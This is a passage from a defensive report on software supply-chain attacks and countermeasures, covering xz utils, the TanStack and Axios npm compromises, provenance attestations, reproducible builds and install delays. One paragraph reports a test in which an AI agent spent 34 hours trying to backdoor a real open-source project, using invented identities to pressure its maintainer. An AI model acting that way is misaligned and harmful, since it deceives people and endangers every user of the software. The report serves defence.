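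Nealon warns against treating the people on such a list as suspects, because many honest contributors use a pseudonym or have little presence online. It is better to ask the longer-serving maintainer how they know the newcomer. Collin could have answered only that Jia Tan had been helpful by email. Debian, by contrast, requires its developers to find a mentor and to meet in person with someone who can vouch for their identity. A government could send someone to such a meeting, but that person would risk being recognized, and it would be hard to do this for many projects at once.

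#### A new name on the release

A change of control is easier to observe than a motive. Jia Tan and Collin each signed the archives they built, so a company that kept a list of who signs the releases it depends on would have noticed a new name on version 5.4.2 in March 2023. That version was clean, as far as anyone knows, but the new name was a reason to look more closely at the following year's releases, especially at the scripts that run during a build. Most new signers are honest successors, but the check takes almost no effort, and a few dozen privileged packages may have only a handful of such changes a year.

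#### An archive that differs from the repository

The altered script existed only in the release archive, so comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed it. A packager who routinely made this comparison wrote on the Debian mailing list that he had only just learned that not everyone's tools did it, as he had assumed. He thought an automatic check might have kept the backdoor out of Debian.

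Legitimate release archives also differ from their repositories. *PyRadar* (2024) compared about 14,000 Python packages with their correct repositories. In about a quarter of them, the archive contained at least one Python file that matched nothing in the repository's history. For the traditional installation script, the file a cautious reviewer would most want to trust, the figure was about one in six. The problem may be more common in Java packages. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) found source files missing from the repository in 23 of the 28 packages it examined. Reviewers would soon ignore a tool that flagged every difference.

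The check becomes useful when a reviewer reads only the differing files that run during a build or installation. If a standard tool generated such a file, the reviewer can run the same tool and compare the results. The xz script would have failed that test, because it was a modified copy of a widely used one.

Building directly from the repository removes the need to compare it with the release. Arch Linux switched to this for xz on the day Debian removed the bad version. A distribution that had built 5.6.0 this way would have had the payload on disk but not the script that activates it. An attacker who expected this would have to put the script in the repository, where anyone can see it and the history records who added it. Because Jia Tan was doing most of the project's work, perhaps no one would have looked. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka,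 2025) argues for using reproducible builds to catch a mismatch between a release and its repository.

#### Files nobody can read

Compression, image and video libraries all need binary test files, so refusing packages that contain them would mean refusing most such libraries. A developer that builds from source can delete the test files before the build and run the tests separately, on a machine whose output it throws away. The xz script would then have had nothing to extract. Some builds will fail without the test files, and the team should find out why, since a finished program rarely needs them. This precaution takes little effort but covers only one hiding place, and an attacker could choose another, such as an image or a data table that the finished program uses.

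### What a record of useful work is worth

Maintainers and companies treat years of good contributions as evidence of good intentions. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translation. The attacker seems to have used translation software, judging by the number of languages, and a grammar checker to find typing errors to correct. This work kept the account busy and attracted little scrutiny. In 2023 Jia Tan also answered users' questions and announced releases, and did more of this than Collin. Only eight of the account's changes were malicious, all from 2024.

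The operation lasted about two and a half years. The expense gave small projects some protection, because few organizations would pay a skilled person to fix spelling mistakes for that long. Przymus and Durieux predicted that language models would make this work cheaper. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The agent used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

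The attempt failed, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such misuse, so it is poor evidence that an AI system could win a maintainer's trust over two years. It is better evidence about the resources such an attempt requires. An attacker who could target only one project in 2021 may soon be able to build trust with dozens at once and abandon those with careful maintainers. A long list of small, correct contributions is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it was when Jia Tan started. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns trust by running a spelling checker, but this would help only where contributors admit to using a tool.

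Some evidence about a contributor is still useful because it is hard to fake at scale, such as a meeting in person, an employer's confirmation that the contributor works there, or a colleague who has known the contributor for years. A project can ask for one of these before it gives someone the right to publish, and still accept patches from anyone.

### What paying or staffing maintainers changes

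Open Source Security argues that the real supply-chain risk is an underpaid, overworked maintainer, and admits to having no easy answer. Open-source funding is uneven. Mastronardi points out that large companies pay the engineers who write most of the Linux kernel, while many small components that everyone depends on get little. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025, nearly a year after the attack, but Finnish fundraising law bars him from taking donations from people in Finland.

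Paying Collin in 2022 would have helped, because he agreed to share control when he had too little time and energy and someone was offering to help. With a salary for two days a week, he could have answered the patches on the list and told Kumar to wait. But he still would not have known who Jia Tan was, and he might have wanted a second maintainer anyway. A salary also doesn't protect a maintainer's own account from attackers like those who deceived the maintainer of axios in 2026.

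Assigning an engineer to a project is probably better value for a company than donating the same sum. The project gets a second reviewer whose employer can vouch for them, which xz utils lacked, and the company gets someone who reads each release and knows the other maintainers. Since the attack, a long-standing contributor to Gentoo has become the second maintainer of xz utils, and the project is more active than it was before Jia Tan arrived. No one can tell how long that will last or how much of it came from the publicity, since hundreds of newcomers turned up in the weeks after the disclosure.

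An AI developer can't assign an engineer to every open-source project it uses. An engineer who spends half a day a week on each could cover about ten, so the developer has to choose projects that run with high privileges, have one maintainer and would be hard to replace. Several companies that depend on the same library could share the work. The engineer should join as a reviewer and ask for publishing rights only if the maintainer wants to give them, because a well-funded company that arrives demanding control would put much the same pressure on the maintainer as Jigar Kumar did.

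For other projects, it may take less work to drop the dependency. The developer who proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma was removing a series of unneeded dependencies and did not know that anyone was attacking liblzma. Systemd accepted the change on 5 March 2024, more than three weeks before Freund's warning, but the distributions had not adopted it by then.

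## Checking where a package was built and from what source

A developer that keeps a dependency still has to verify that each new file comes from the project it trusts. It can check the file's signature or provenance attestation, or see whether an independent build of the same source produces an identical file. Each check proves something different, and in 2026 attackers repeatedly published malware with valid attestations.

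### What each check proves

A signature proves only who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance attestation, the build pipeline's signed record, covers the step before release. It names the repository and code version the pipeline started from, the instructions it followed and the file it produced. The record is only as trustworthy as the pipeline, so SLSA grades pipelines in levels:

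| Build level | Requirement | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | An attacker who gets code into the build can corrupt the package |
| 3 | The service also stops builds from affecting one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The source code or the build instructions may be malicious |

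A level applies to one package and not to its dependencies. A Level 3 program may contain components with no provenance at all.

An outsider can repeat a reproducible build to confirm that a published file matches a particular source, without trusting the original build machine. The source itself may still be malicious.

The next table gives the likely result of each check in three of the attacks described so far.

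| Attack | Signature | Provenance attestation | Reproducible build |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No. SolarWinds signed the corrupted file | Not at Level 2, because the record would have named the right source and build server. Level 3 would have made the attack harder | Yes, if SolarWinds had rebuilt Orion on separately run machines |
| 3CX, 2023 | No. 3CX signed the corrupted app | Not at Level 2, because the attackers were inside both official build systems. Level 3 would have made the attack harder | Yes, if 3CX had rebuilt the app on clean machines, with clean copies of the libraries bundled in it |
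| xz utils, 2024 | No. Jia Tan had the right to sign releases | Yes, if distributions had accepted only archives that a pipeline built from the repository | Only if the rebuild started from the repository |

In the xz case, whether a rebuild would have exposed the backdoor depends on what counts as the source. Debian built its package from Jia Tan's archive, so anyone repeating the build from that archive would have got the same backdoored library, and the check would have passed. If a pipeline had built the archive from the public repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the malicious script in that repository.

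According to SLSA, its higher levels only make an attack like the one on SolarWinds harder. Level 3 protects builds from one another, but an intruder who controls the build service can get around that protection. Rebuilding the software and comparing the results is a stronger check, though only the vendor can do this for closed-source products like SolarWinds's. According to SLSA, developing several independent build systems is probably too expensive for a vendor, but SolarWinds now runs three, so a vendor of its size can evidently afford it.

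### TanStack, 11 May 2026: malware from the project's own pipeline

TanStack released its packages through trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025 so that projects would not have to store a publishing token. As Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow (a file of automated steps) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges that for a credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches a provenance attestation automatically. npm still states in its documentation that the tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but the attacker extracted one from TanStack's pipeline.

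Linsley (2026), in TanStack's *Postmortem*, blames three weaknesses, each of which the attack needed:

1. **An outsider's code ran with the project's standing.** Anyone can propose a change to a public project, which is called a pull request. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs a newcomer's code, but one TanStack workflow, which measured the size of the finished product, used a trigger that skipped this step.
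2. **Trusted and untrusted workflows shared a cache.** A cache is a store of downloaded packages that saves time on later builds. The measuring workflow could write to the cache that the release workflow read. Its author had tried to give it read-only permissions, but those did not cover the cache.
3. **The release workflow could request an identity token throughout its run.** Any program running on the same machine could take the token from memory, even while the workflow was only running tests.

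The attacker opened a pull request at 10:49 UTC, and by 11:29 the poisoned cache was in place. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it would have seen no changes. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's program took the identity token and used it to publish straight to npm. A second accepted fix set off the same sequence. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages, without stealing an npm password or token.

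None of the techniques was new. A researcher had documented the cache problem in 2024, and the attacker copied the script that read the token from memory from a March 2025 attack, including the script's attribution line.

The packages' attestations were genuine and named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, reported that they met SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) disagreed because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, while Level 3 requires separate caches and a signing identity that the build cannot access. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but the attack did violate both requirements. A build service that met them would have blocked the route from the stranger's pull request to the release.

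### How outsiders noticed, and how the worm spread

The attacker's program broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its official publishing step and failed, but packages appeared on npm anyway. According to SLSA, an alert for any release from a failed run would have exposed this within minutes. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases.

StepSecurity's automated scanner of new packages detected the attack. At about 19:50 an outside researcher also posted an analysis on TanStack's public issue tracker, identifying a strange extra dependency in the corrupted packages. Linsley says the attack was discovered about 20 minutes after publication, though by his timeline it was 24 minutes after the second batch and 30 after the first. He credits Kurmi with the discovery in one place and an account named carlini in another, and the two may well have found it independently. He also considers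 the broken tests lucky, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours.

Removing the packages took much longer. npm doesn't let a publisher withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to do it. At about 21:00 the maintainers began deprecating the versions, which warns users but doesn't prevent installation. The Nx contributor whose stolen token later led to the GitHub breach installed a malicious version roughly 50 minutes after the researcher's public warning.

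On each machine, the malware searched for cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and server login keys. It sent them out through the file service of Session, an encrypted messaging app, so defenders had no attacker-run command server to shut down. It then looked up which other packages the victim could publish and released new versions containing a copy of itself. SLSA reports that the worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral and the automation company UiPath, and two OpenAI employees were among those affected. Grafana Labs brought in Mandiant, which found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with code Grafana delivers to users.

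A clean, independent rebuild would have revealed the attack. The attestations pointed to TanStack's real source code, which did not contain the malware, so the rebuilt package would have differed from the published one. But the rebuild would have protected users only if it finished before they installed the package, and researchers who examined the published files found the malware in about half an hour.

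### When the attestation names the wrong place

Three weeks later, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing another credential-stealing worm. They had used a maintainer's hijacked account to add a fake release workflow to short-lived branches, which are side copies of a project's code. Proulx (2026), of the security firm BoostSecurity, explains that npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename and not the branch. The attestations were valid and correctly recorded the unusual branch, but nobody checked it. A customer who accepted only releases from Red Hat's main branch would have refused these packages, though the same rule would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages.

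In September 2026, another compromised npm package had valid provenance, according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026).

In October the security firm Bloom published a flaw in trusted publishing. npm identified a project's GitHub repository by its name, not by the permanent number GitHub also gives it. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could often claim the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that this worked only if the project had set up trusted publishing but had never published from that repository. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, and tested the attack on a package of its own. The resulting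 release had a valid attestation, and a customer who checked only the repository's name would have seen the one they expected.

Bloom told GitHub about the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October GitHub announced that a trusted-publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it. The first successful release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz reports that GitHub did not say whether this also covers setups that had published before the change. Nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

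### What origin checks still prevent

Origin checks are still useful despite these cases. In each one the attacker had to get into a project's pipeline, take over a maintainer's account or find an abandoned repository name, whereas without the checks a leaked publishing token would often have been enough. SLSA's example is the 2021 attack on Codecov, a code-testing service, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file. An attestation would have shown that the file did not come from Codecov's normal build.

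The checks also catch impostor packages. Dependency confusion, in which an attacker uploads a public package under the name of a company's private one, has already reached AI software. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) cites an attack on test versions of PyTorch, the machine-learning library. Level 2 provenance works against this attack because the attacker can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository.

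A missing attestation can also be a warning. GitHub says that when a package stops using trusted publishing, open-source community members investigate whether an attacker with stolen credentials published the new version. This works only for projects that normally use trusted publishing, and it doesn't catch an attacker who gets into the pipeline.

Attestations probably also speed up an investigation once someone reports a compromise. TanStack's attestations showed the exact workflow, and by 21:30, about two hours after the first malicious release, the maintainers had found how the attacker got in. They had still removed colleagues' access in case someone's computer was the source.

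The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, judged that trusted publishing was not ready for critical projects. It objected that an attacker who took over an account could switch trusted publishing off, and that people could still publish with ordinary tokens. A project can now forbid tokens, but an attacker can still undo any setting that the stolen account can change on its own. Even so, trusted publishing is safer for most projects than a token that stays valid for months.

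### Which pipelines to accept

An AI developer can't simply refuse packages without attestations. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had them, depending on the registry. Some packages lack them for innocent reasons, because npm doesn't create attestations for releases from private repositories or for those built on CircleCI, a commercial build service.

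The better rule is to record where each package normally comes from and hold any version that differs until a person approves it. For a package with attestations, the record should include the repository, its permanent number where available, the workflow, the branch and the build service that ran the workflow. If a new version of such a package has no attestation, it also needs approval. This rule would have stopped Red Hat's corrupted packages, and most honest projects change their release process rarely enough for someone to review each change.

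The check has to be automatic. Bloom estimates that AI coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies, and no one will check that many by hand. The simplest place to run the check is an internal registry between the developer's computers and the public registries, where it covers laptops, agents and pipelines. If checking every dependency takes too long, SLSA suggests that one trusted party do the checks and sign a summary for everyone else.

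The developer should require Level 3 for its own software and ask how the build service achieves it. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that its own programmers don't write. SLSA points out that this moves trust to whoever controls the workflow. An AI company should therefore let very few people edit it, because one bad change could affect every product that uses it.

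### Who may start a release

Once TanStack had registered its release workflow with npm, no person had to approve a release. The same month, npm added staged publishing, which lets a pipeline place a new version in a waiting area where nobody can download it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Since September, maintainers have been able to approve a version only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). If TanStack had allowed its workflow only to stage releases, the attacker would have needed a maintainer to approve 84 unplanned versions.

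In August, InfoQ (2026) described staged and trusted publishing as optional and unevenly adopted. An AI developer that publishes packages should permit only staged releases and forbid ordinary tokens. It should also require each release to be approved by someone other than the person who started it, as Nx now does, because npm itself requires approval from only one maintainer.

Restricting which branch can publish takes two settings. Trusted publishing has an optional field for an environment, a named set of release rules on GitHub. Many projects leave the field blank, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*. Filling it in helps only if the project also limits that environment to its release branch on GitHub. Anyone who can edit the environment can remove the limit, so ordinary contributors should not have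 permission to edit it.

The number of publishers also matters. Seven people could publish TanStack's packages, and Linsley describes them as seven separate targets for credential theft. A company can usually manage with two or three, as long as one is always available.

### Keeping outsiders' code out of the release

A public project has to test strangers' code before accepting it. The tests should run on a machine with no secrets and with a cache that no trusted workflow reads. The release should start with no cache, as npm's documentation recommends, which adds a few minutes of downloading.

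Permission to request an identity token should be limited to a small final job that only uploads the finished package. TanStack's release workflow had this permission while it was installing packages and running tests, so the attacker's program could steal a token. With separate jobs, the program could still have altered the package during the build, but the attacker could have published only packages that TanStack was about to release, and only if the tests passed.

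GitHub changed several defaults in June 2026. Its standard tool for fetching code now refuses to fetch a stranger's code in workflows started by the triggers that attackers commonly exploit, and workflows that strangers can start can no longer write to the shared cache. npm also refuses identity tokens from workflows started by the trigger TanStack used or by a comment on an issue. These changes would probably have blocked the TanStack attack at two points. However, a project can opt out of the restriction on fetching code, and a project that pinned the tool to an exact version, as security guides advise, keeps the old behaviour until someone updates it. An AI developer should check its own workflows rather than assume the new defaults apply.

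Monitoring can catch what these rules miss. A company that already watches for unplanned releases under its name should also page someone if a failed workflow publishes anything. GitHub is testing a tool that logs outgoing connections from workflow machines, which might have shown stolen credentials being sent out.

### How practical reproducible builds are in 2026

Linux distributions are the furthest along with these checks because they build packages on their own machines and keep the build instructions. Volunteers now independently rebuild Debian's official packages at a public site, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice. Similar work is under way for NixOS and openSUSE. An AI developer can use the Debian results to check much of a server's operating system with little effort, but such a rebuild would have reproduced the xz backdoor.

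Packages from public registries are much harder to check. Developers build npm and PyPI packages on whatever machines they like, and the registry often has no complete record of how they did it. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries using only public information. Depending on the registry, 53% to 87% of the rebuilds that finished matched the published package, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps and documentation. The main obstacle was working out which version of the source code the developer had used. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages did not list a valid repository.

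Dietrich and White tested two automatic rebuilding tools on popular Python packages. They excluded 1,731 of 12,180 releases because these contained compiled parts, which neither tool can build. Of the remaining 10,449, one tool rebuilt 68.0% and the other 56.5%. But only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt packages were identical to the published ones, so each tool exactly reproduced about one release in ten. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless. Among rebuilds from the same source, 60.2% of one tool's and 78.9% of the other's matched the published packages when harmless differences were ignored.

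A company that blocked every package it couldn't reproduce would block most of PyPI. It is more realistic to rebuild the packages that run on build servers and training machines, and to investigate when a rebuild that used to match the published package stops matching. The work doesn't need much equipment, since Dietrich and White ran their whole experiment on one Apple computer in about 24 days.

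Machine-learning packages are particularly hard to check because many of the important ones contain compiled code. Python libraries for training models often include parts written in C++, Rust or CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and reproducing the compiled parts requires the exact versions of the original tools. Solarin and colleagues treat compiled code as a basic limit on verification. Attackers have already targeted machine-learning packages. Dietrich and White describe how someone hijacked the release workflow of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package, and added a program that mined cryptocurrency.

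For these packages, the developer can skip the comparison and run only copies it has built itself from reviewed source, on machines it controls. This protects it from a corrupted release pipeline at the original project, though not from malicious source code. Each package needs an engineer who can keep its build working through every update, so a company might do this for PyTorch and perhaps a dozen others that run next to model weights. It can't build Nvidia's closed libraries from source, so it has to judge them as it would any other vendor's signed updates.

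## Pinning versions and waiting before installing new ones

Refusing any version less than a week old would have kept out the malicious TanStack releases, whereas checking where packages came from would not have. A developer can also pin versions so that outside code changes only when its staff decide to change it. OpenAI ran malicious packages twice in the spring of 2026, and both times the waiting period, the pinning, or both were missing.

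### What a pin fixes

Programmers usually specify a range of versions for a package, such as anything from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, and the installer takes the newest version that fits. npm writes such a range by default when a developer adds a package. The installer then picks up security fixes without any effort from the developer, but it can also install malware the same way. Pinning replaces the range with a single version.

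Pinning only a project's direct dependencies, the packages it names itself, does little to reduce its exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, counting transitive ones, pinning the direct dependencies increased this exposure. About a quarter of the GitHub projects were that large. Pinning can increase exposure because npm tries to install one copy of a package when several others need it. A pin can make their requirements incompatible, so npm installs two versions, and each may bring in more packages with version ranges of their own.

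For finished applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in the project, including transitive ones. It normally also records a hash, or fingerprint, of each package, so installation fails if the registry later serves a different file under the same version number. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample stored npm's lock file with their code.

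A lock file protects a build only if the build machine installs strictly from it, and it gives no protection when someone updates it. If an engineer updates it while a malicious version is on the registry, the file records that version and its hash, and every colleague and build machine using the file then installs the malicious version. Because a lock file controls only when versions change, developers also need a release-age delay to restrict which versions an update can install.

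Build pipelines also use ready-made steps from other projects, which GitHub calls actions. A workflow can refer to an action by a tag, which is a label such as "v2", or by the hash of a commit, one saved state of the code. The action's owner, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can move a tag to different code at any time. In March 2026 TeamPCP, the group that later attacked TanStack, moved 75 of the 76 tags of an action that runs Trivy, a security scanner, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Workflows that used the tag of a long-established version received the attackers' new code. A waiting period based on the version's original date would not have blocked that code, but a workflow that used a commit hash would have kept running the old code.

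Python packages had a similar weakness, because someone with a stolen token could add a file to an old release. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera of Google, 2026) reports that since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old.

### Axios, 31 March 2026: three hours on npm

JavaScript programs use Axios to send requests over the internet, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. In mid-March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. According to Saayman's account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list, the attackers invited him to a Slack chat workspace with the company's branding. People shared LinkedIn posts in its channels, and it had profiles, which he presumes were fake, of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers.

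The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting that a group of people seemed to be attending. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be a Teams component, and it gave the attackers control of his computer and access to his npm account. Jia Tan had needed more than a year of useful work to get publishing rights to xz utils, but these attackers got similar rights in about two weeks by deceiving someone who already had them.

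At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published Axios 1.14.1, which pulled in the malicious dependency they had prepared. About 40 minutes later, they did the same with version 0.30.4, for people still using an older line of the package. The dependency installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026).

Outsiders noticed the compromise at around 01:00 and reported it on the project's public page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another contributor told the community about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

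Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group that it tracked as UNC1069 and now calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Datadog, a monitoring company whose Security Labs publishes research on such attacks, disclosed in *axios npm supply chain compromise* that the campaign had affected several components it maintains.

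### Axios in OpenAI's signing process

During those three hours, a GitHub workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, the workflow had access to the company's signing certificate and to its credentials for notarization, the check Apple runs on an app before macOS will open it without a warning. The certificate covered ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. An attacker who copied both the certificate and the credentials could have distributed malware that a Mac would accept as an OpenAI app.

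OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI still treated the certificate as stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, signed new versions of its Mac apps with a new certificate, and worked with Apple to block further notarization with the old one. It also checked its past notarizations and found no unexpected ones. Users had until 8 May to update, because revoking the old certificate immediately could have stopped legitimate apps from opening.

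The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The incident did not affect passwords, API keys (which customers' programs use to access its models), or the company's apps for other platforms.

OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. An action in it "used a floating tag, as opposed to a specific commit hash", and the workflow had no release-age delay for new packages. The missing delay was probably the more important fault. OpenAI did not name the action or explain how it brought in Axios. If the action fetched the newest Axios each time it ran, pinning the action to a commit hash would have kept its own code from changing but still let the malicious package in. Even a one-day delay would have kept version 1.14.1 out, provided it covered the packages the action installed.

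npm had offered a built-in delay only since February 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*, though other installers had one earlier. The idea itself was older. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) traces it to tools that propose updates automatically, one of which introduced a delay in 2019 to reduce the number of proposals. Few security teams had therefore had long to adopt it as a defence. A workflow that holds a company's signing certificate was still one of the first places to do so.

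### TanStack on two OpenAI laptops

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began rolling out stronger controls, including a delay before installing newly released packages, tighter protection for pipeline credentials, and software that checks the provenance of new packages. On 11 May, 41 days after the Axios attack, the malicious TanStack packages reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), those settings would have prevented the download.

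That was probably due to the delay rather than the provenance check, because the malicious packages had valid attestations but researchers exposed them within about half an hour.

The malware got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could reach, and took what OpenAI describes as limited credential material. The repositories also contained certificates for signing the company's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced all the credentials in those repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and replaced its signing certificates. Mac users had to update again by 12 June. The update deadline for the previous certificate replacement had passed three days before the TanStack attack.

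OpenAI again reported no evidence of harm to user data, production systems, intellectual property or published software. It found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials or that the attackers had returned. It did not mention model weights separately, although intellectual property would normally include them. These are OpenAI's own findings from two days after the attack, when an investigation is rarely complete.

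OpenAI's phased rollout is understandable, since a new setting on thousands of laptops can disrupt many people's work, but the order of the rollout deserves more scrutiny. Anyone who can read a repository containing signing certificates should get the delay on installing new versions in the first week, before colleagues whose laptops give access to nothing valuable. If an AI developer enforces the delay in its internal registry, the delay applies whether or not a laptop has the new settings.

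### What a delay would have stopped

A delay works if someone discovers and removes the malicious version before the waiting period ends. The table applies 7-day and 30-day delays to six attacks.

| Attack | How long the malicious version was available | 7-day delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, May 2026 | 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace, 36 on Open VSX | Stops it | Stops it |
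| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Stops it | Stops it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Less than two hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| Axios, March 2026 | Just under three hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| xz utils, 2024 | 34 days | Does not stop it | Shortens the exposure to four days |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | About nine months | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The two figures for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models from many providers, are less certain than the others. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the 40 minutes, counting from 10:39 UTC, but Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48, so the true window was probably longer. For October, StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* puts the build at 11:21 and the removal no later than 13:00. Neither uncertainty matters to a company that waits a day before installing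 new versions.

The result in the xz row depends on a few days. A company with a 30-day delay could have installed version 5.6.0 from 25 March 2024, and Andres Freund publicly warned about the backdoor on 29 March. If he had not found it that month, the delay would have given the company little protection.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides a better sample than six famous cases. It reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone published malware with a maintainer's stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing new versions would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The registry's removal time for the remaining release is unknown.

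Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule in the installer pnpm that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. The rule would have flagged only 17 of the 41, including both malicious versions of Axios, because the other packages had no such evidence to begin with. For this kind of attack, waiting a day works much better than checking origins, and it requires nothing of the project that publishes the package.

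The sample leaves out attackers who take their time. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, corrupting an open-source package takes less planning and money than corrupting a vendor's product, but it is noisy, and people usually discover it much sooner. Attacks on vendors' source code or update systems are still rare, and the recent ones were mostly espionage against a few chosen victims. From June to December 2025, for example, attackers controlled the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++, and no reasonable waiting period would have lasted that long.

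Waiting therefore defeats thieves who need to infect many machines quickly but does little against a patient attacker with a well-hidden backdoor. The quick attackers are not all amateurs, since Google blames a North Korean group for the Axios compromise. But a state that wanted one company's model weights would have good reason to choose the slow method. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* likewise says its own delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

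### How long to wait

Advice on how long to wait varies. Google recommends at least 24 hours. In July 2026, GitHub set a default delay of three days for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, which applies to every project that does not opt out. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommends seven days, which is also the most common choice among projects that set a delay themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set a delay before GitHub changed the default, and none of the 135 permanently removed it.

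Waiting seven days is a sensible default for an AI developer. It covers nearly every attack in Santos-Grueiro's sample and leaves time for a weekend or a public holiday, when fewer people are looking. Waiting 30 days instead would have stopped no more of the attacks in the table, and it would delay every ordinary bug fix by another 23 days.

The developer can get a much longer delay for its servers' operating systems, without managing the delay itself, by running a distribution's stable edition. A stable edition consists of versions that users of the test editions have already run for months, with security fixes added. Companies on a stable edition never received the xz backdoor. A build server or training machine should not run anything newer without a specific reason.

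A delay setting can also fail to block new releases. pnpm has had a one-day delay by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro notes that it still installs a release less than a day old if no older one meets the request. Recent versions of pnpm refuse to do this if the project sets the delay explicitly. A delay in one project's settings also has no effect when a researcher installs a package by hand outside the project, which is another reason to enforce the delay in an internal registry.

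An internal registry keeps copies of the packages it downloads, so it may continue to serve a malicious version after the public registry has removed it. CISA advised organizations to search these stored copies for the malicious versions of Axios. The team that runs the registry should be able to block a version everywhere within minutes of a public warning.

### Security patches that cannot wait

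The most serious objection to pinning and waiting is that they also delay security fixes. He and colleagues found that projects that pin their dependencies are much more likely to run versions with known flaws unless they keep updating. The Kaseya attack, which came while customers were waiting for a patch, shows how much harm a few days' delay can do when criminals already know about a flaw.

Waiting a week after an advisory can be riskier than waiting a week before it, because anyone can then read where to look for the flaw. *Original Sin of npm (2026)* found a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable npm package version and the first public advisory about the flaw. Attackers may not have known about the flaw for most of that time either, so the long gap does not make another week trivial or answer the objection.

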